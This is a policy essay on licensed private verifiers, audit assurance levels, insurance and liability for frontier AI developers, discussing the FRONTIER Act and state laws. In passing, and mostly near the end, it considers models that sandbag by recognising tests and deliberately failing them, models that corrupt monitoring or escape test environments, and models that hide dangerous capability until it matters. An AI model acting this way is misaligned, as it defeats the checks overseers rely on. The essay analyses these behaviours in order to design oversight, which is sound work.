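Most American proposals would have government-licensed private organisations oversee AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes two influential versions. Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators and the government holds those regulators to safety standards. Dean Ball proposes "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. In both, the government sets the outcomes and competing verifiers work out how to test for them.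 Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that nobody can expect companies to evaluate themselves.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply this model to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate, which goes beyond the compliance audit in Illinois. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not receive the report first and ask for a softer version. The verifier and developer could still discuss the findings informally beforehand.

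Officials could order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. They would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But injured people could sue a verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The test of adequacy is also loose, because precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a more dangerous model because it was more useful.

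The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, which could affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill is still at an early stage, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it went to House committees on 23 July.

Two states have already legislated. California's SB 813 originally offered civil immunity for harms caused by any AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The bill became law on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, although Weil had written in July that it had failed. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes the approved bill as a framework for independent third-party assessments.

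Connecticut's version, part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), is a trial that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the state may approve up to five verifiers. A developer sued for injury or property damage can show the court its certificate, unless the developer was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required fix. It can't use the certificate against the state. An official evaluation is due by the end of 2028, 15 months after the trial begins, which is long enough to learn whether developers take part but probably too soon to tell whether verified models cause less harm.

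Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but only if its officials had the expertise to assess the verifiers' technical judgements. Governments are turning to private verifiers because their own officials lack that expertise.

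However, rechecking a sample takes far fewer experts than doing every assessment. If three of a verifier's findings are false and officials recheck a random fifth of all its findings, they have a 49% chance of checking at least one of the false ones. A regulator could also fund audits through a levy on developers and assign each developer an auditor at random. The Gujarat experiment supports combining these measures, although it can't show how much each contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists levies, funds run by regulators and payment by insurers as possible alternatives to payment by the developer, but recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence.

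Assigning auditors by lot works only if there are enough of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many of their organisations are small and so risk depending on developers for money, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

An investigator's independence depends on personal connections as well as funding. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. The field is so small that banning all personal connections could exclude most qualified people,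 so it may be more practical to disclose connections and have a second team recheck the work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may assess a developer or what independence means, so an auditor could review safeguards that it had helped to design. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real.

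Weil proposes to solve the problem of payment by replacing the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would examine them or hire specialists to do so. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier earns its fee even if its assessment is wrong. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, a product tester, because they lost money when electrical faults burned buildings down. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay.

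The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' precautions. Insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. They can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the safeguards customers describe exist, so they would have to rely on the same documents as regulators.

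### How deep should an audit go?

An independent auditor can still be misled if it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Time and access | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
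| 2. Moderate | Several months; partial access to models' internal workings, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Careless testing; selective reporting | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
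| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI companies.

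At the first level, auditors accept most of what the developer tells them without checking it, so they can't reliably tell a safe developer from one that is good at documentation. The second level is the lowest at which auditors compare documents with practice, for example by rerunning some of the developer's tests. A law that required only "an independent audit" would let developers buy a first-level audit and advertise it as a second-level one.

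An accurate audit of one model can also give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one, or change a filter after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". They therefore want audits to cover the whole company and their conclusions to lapse when important conditions change.

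Auditors also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside his company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards both fear that evaluators who share an office with employees will come to identify with the company. Their concern fits the evidence on medical device inspectors who know the factory they are inspecting, and is a reason to rotate the evaluators.

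Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. If the full report went straight to a regulator, as under the FRONTIER Act, the company could still withhold sensitive information from competitors but not from officials.

### What should auditors check?

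Selective reporting is hard to spot in a finished report, but auditors can find it by choosing which raw records to inspect. Suppose a developer has 200 test logs and has altered ten of them. An auditor who picks 20 at random has a 66% chance of seeing at least one altered log, and one who picks 40 has a 90% chance. The developer must not know in advance which logs the auditor will pick, or be able to leave any off the list the auditor picks from.

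Records of computing power can help show whether a developer has declared all its training runs and large tests. Each one uses computing time, so an auditor can compare the total used with what the declared work would need, just as PIP's certifier could have compared gel purchases with implants. The comparison is harder for AI because a company can use the same machines for many purposes. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing power on trust.

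Auditors should also use tests that the developer hasn't seen, since Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data showed that training for a known test can raise a score substantially. The auditor must run the questions on the developer's model without revealing them, and the developer wants to keep the model secret too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing environment that protects both, but only with small systems. When tests are secret, outsiders also can't judge whether the questions were good, and auditors must keep writing new ones.

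Surprise visits are suited to checking conduct that a developer can tidy up before a scheduled audit. An inspector might ask to see the current version of a safety filter, or watch staff respond to a simulated alert. Randomly chosen safety inspections reduced injuries in California's workplaces, although nobody has tested whether surprise visits make AI safer. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at the fourth level, alongside hardware checks that don't yet work well enough. Regulators can start simple visits without waiting for that hardware, and should choose at least some of them at random. Frankel and Kartik's model implies that regulators should trust a developer with a good record somewhat less than the data seem to justify. Giving every developer a minimum chance of inspection is a practical way to commit to that.

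Regulators can also score developers' forecasts, as banking supervisors do when they backtest banks' models. Before a release, a developer would state the probability of events that outsiders can observe, such as someone breaking a particular safeguard within 30 days. A common score is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

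Suppose a developer gives each of 20 safeguards a 10% chance of failing, and six fail. Its average Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better, and forecasts of 30% would have scored 0.21. If the failures were independent and the 10% forecasts were right, six or more safeguards would fail only about 1% of the time, so even 20 forecasts can be enough to detect serious overconfidence. But a developer that correctly predicts many failures also scores well, so a regulator can use the score to judge how far to trust a developer's claims, but not how safe its models are. Outsiders must also count the failures, because otherwise the developer could improve its score by failing to notice them.

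### Reporting incidents without punishing candour

Reporting rules work badly when reporting an incident costs a developer more than staying silent. Suppose officials would discover an unreported incident 20% of the time and fine the developer $50 million. The expected fine is then $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would report the incident if doing so cost less than that. It would stay silent if the report would lead to a $30 million lawsuit.

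Regulators can encourage firms to report incidents by reducing the consequences of reporting or increasing the penalties for silence. CSIS proposes an AI incident database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. The database would also give insurers some of the data they lack. Leniency should cover the act of reporting, not the harm itself. For example, a regulator might promise not to base a fine on a prompt and complete report, while victims could still sue using other evidence. However, some careless developers would escape fines they deserved.

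The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, but its reporting rules include no promise of leniency. State attorneys general could request the reports. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, since it includes stolen model weights and loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. The public could also report incidents, which would help officials find what developers had missed or left out. The 72-hour reporting deadline would start only when a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened, so developers that monitored their systems poorly would have less to report.

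Voluntary reporting has the same gap. Curi describes a framework that OpenAI published in September 2026 for disclosing its models' misconduct, which calls for outside auditors in complicated cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told her he welcomed such efforts but that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

Employees can fill some of these gaps if the law protects them. Like SB 53, Connecticut's new AI law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. An earlier draft of the federal bill also had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has none. Leaving out that section saves little, because investigating a tip costs officials far less than auditing a company. But tips can be mistaken or malicious, and employees can't report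 a danger that nobody has noticed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to employees who reveal undisclosed computing power. A bounty could compensate someone who risks a well-paid career, but it might also tempt staff to delay reporting a problem until it was serious enough to earn a larger bounty.

### Liability and its limits

Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it even if no rule mentions the danger. But American law may let AI developers avoid paying. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in a new field. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A liability insurer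 pays only what its customer owes, so it has little reason to demand precautions against harm the customer isn't liable for.

Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed a company's assets. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $40 billion in harm, and it could remove the risk for $200 million a year. The expected harm is $400 million a year, so society would gain from the precaution. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year, so it saves money by doing nothing.

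If the law required $30 billion of insurance, the premium would be at least $300 million. The developer would then gain from taking the precaution if the insurer could verify it and lowered the premium. An insurer with many customers might also demand precautions that protect people other than the developer. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and gains when one fire-resistant house protects the others. Its author works for an AI insurer.

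No private insurer could cover the worst AI catastrophes. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. For losses above its coverage limit, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premiums don't reflect the risk of those losses. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for dangers that premiums don't reflect.

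He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Developers would then have a reason to watch their rivals, though a careful company would pay for a careless one's mistakes.

Other proposals collect money before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024) would have developers pay a fee for each training run in return for government cover against disasters, and recommends basing the fee on the effective computing power used. Such a fee is easy to administer, but if it depended on computing power alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, and a separate entity holds it in safe assets until a defined catastrophe happens or the bond expires, so the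 developer keeps its right to the money even if it goes bankrupt. The investors receive regular payments in return for the risk. The bond helps only if its terms cover the catastrophe that occurs.

Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses that involve the largest risks. Suppose one in 100 such incidents becomes a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Damages of $10 billion for each near miss would make developers face the full expected cost while they could still pay it. But courts would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to do so reliably. Such damages would also give developers a powerful reason to hide near misses. To counter this, courts would have to set much lower damages for developers that reported promptly, which would weaken the deterrent Weil wants.

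### How much documentation should the law demand?

A good rule would require records that staff already need or that an investigator can check. Four are especially useful: a test plan dated before the test, a complete list of models and test runs, the raw logs, and an incident log. A long account of the company's safety culture is easier to embellish, and AI has made it very easy to write. Regulators could limit the length of such accounts or stop asking for them.

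The FRONTIER Act would require more of bigger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual compliance audit. Only the largest would need a licensed verifier.

Fixed costs matter less to developers of this size than to most start-ups. An annual $600,000 audit would cost a developer in the middle group at most 0.18% of its AI spending, and an annual $5 million audit would cost one in the top group at most 0.15%. These figures leave out the developer's own staff time, which could cost more than the auditor. The industry has objected to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the earlier federal draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan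 AI regulation bill*.

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would escape the framework and audit duties, even if it used a very capable model internally. Spending or computing power would be a better guide to the danger than revenue.

Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might abandon products if they needed even the first level of audit. For most smaller companies that only adapt other developers' models, a short standard form and a public test they could run cheaply would work better, with a full audit only for a model that showed a dangerous ability.

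### Can outcomes guide rules about catastrophes that must never happen?

For AI, regulators can count warning signs, such as stolen weights, broken safeguards and models escaping a test environment, instead of catastrophes. This could address the objection that paying attention to outcomes makes sense for workplace injuries but not for a catastrophe that society can't allow even once.

Suppose an industry has 50 containment failures a year and one in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, which means about one catastrophe every 20 years. If a rule halved the risk by cutting failures to 25 a year, regulators would see the drop within a year, and a drop that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

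That reasoning assumes that the same proportion of failures will become catastrophes. If developers prevented only the harmless failures, the total could halve without any reduction in the danger. Weil expects much the same precautions to reduce both ordinary and extreme harms, and cites the weakened safeguards and failed containment in the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right about theft and escape, but a model that behaved well until it could do great damage might not produce smaller failures as a warning.

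Someone needs the power to act on dangers that have no warning signs before there is harm to measure. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Officials may hesitate to use this power because a mistaken order could cost a company billions, and they would depend heavily on the quality of the verifier's evidence.

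### How the checks would apply to one dangerous-capability test

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a well-defended practice network. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. The developer reports that the model failed all 20 attempts and prepares to release it.

An official can tell from the report alone if a test used too few attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, and the developer would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Asking for the number of attempts is therefore worthwhile and takes almost no effort.

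But suppose the developer ran three batches of 20 attempts and reported only the batch without a success. It also gave the model poor hacking tools, and with better ones the model would succeed in 15% of attempts. Staff are also using a stronger internal version that isn't in the report.

| Check | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Too few attempts | The two unreported batches |
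| Comparing logs with a complete list of test runs | The two unreported batches | The poor tools |
| A secret test with better tools | The 15% success rate | A model that recognises tests and holds back |
| A surprise visit and a check of computing records | The stronger internal version | A version that used little computing power and that staff concealed |
| Protected reports from staff | An instruction to publish only the best batch | A danger that no employee had noticed |
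| Incident reports and scored forecasts | Overconfidence about safeguards, after release | Attacks that nobody detects |
| Liability and insurance | Neglect that an insurer can see and price | Harm beyond the insurance cover |

The secret test is the most powerful of these checks if the model doesn't recognise it. If the model made 40 attempts with good tools, the auditor would almost certainly see at least one success. But if it recognised 90% of the attempts as tests and deliberately failed them, its apparent success rate would fall to 1.5%, and the auditor's chance of seeing a success would be only 45%. More attempts would help, unless the model learned to recognise every test.

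The checks also take time. A secret test might take days, but an audit at the second level takes months, during which a rival could release its own model. A regulator could require only the secret test and a comparison of the logs before release, and let the rest of the audit continue afterwards. The developer could first offer the model to a small, closely monitored group of customers, so that fewer people could misuse it if the test result was wrong.
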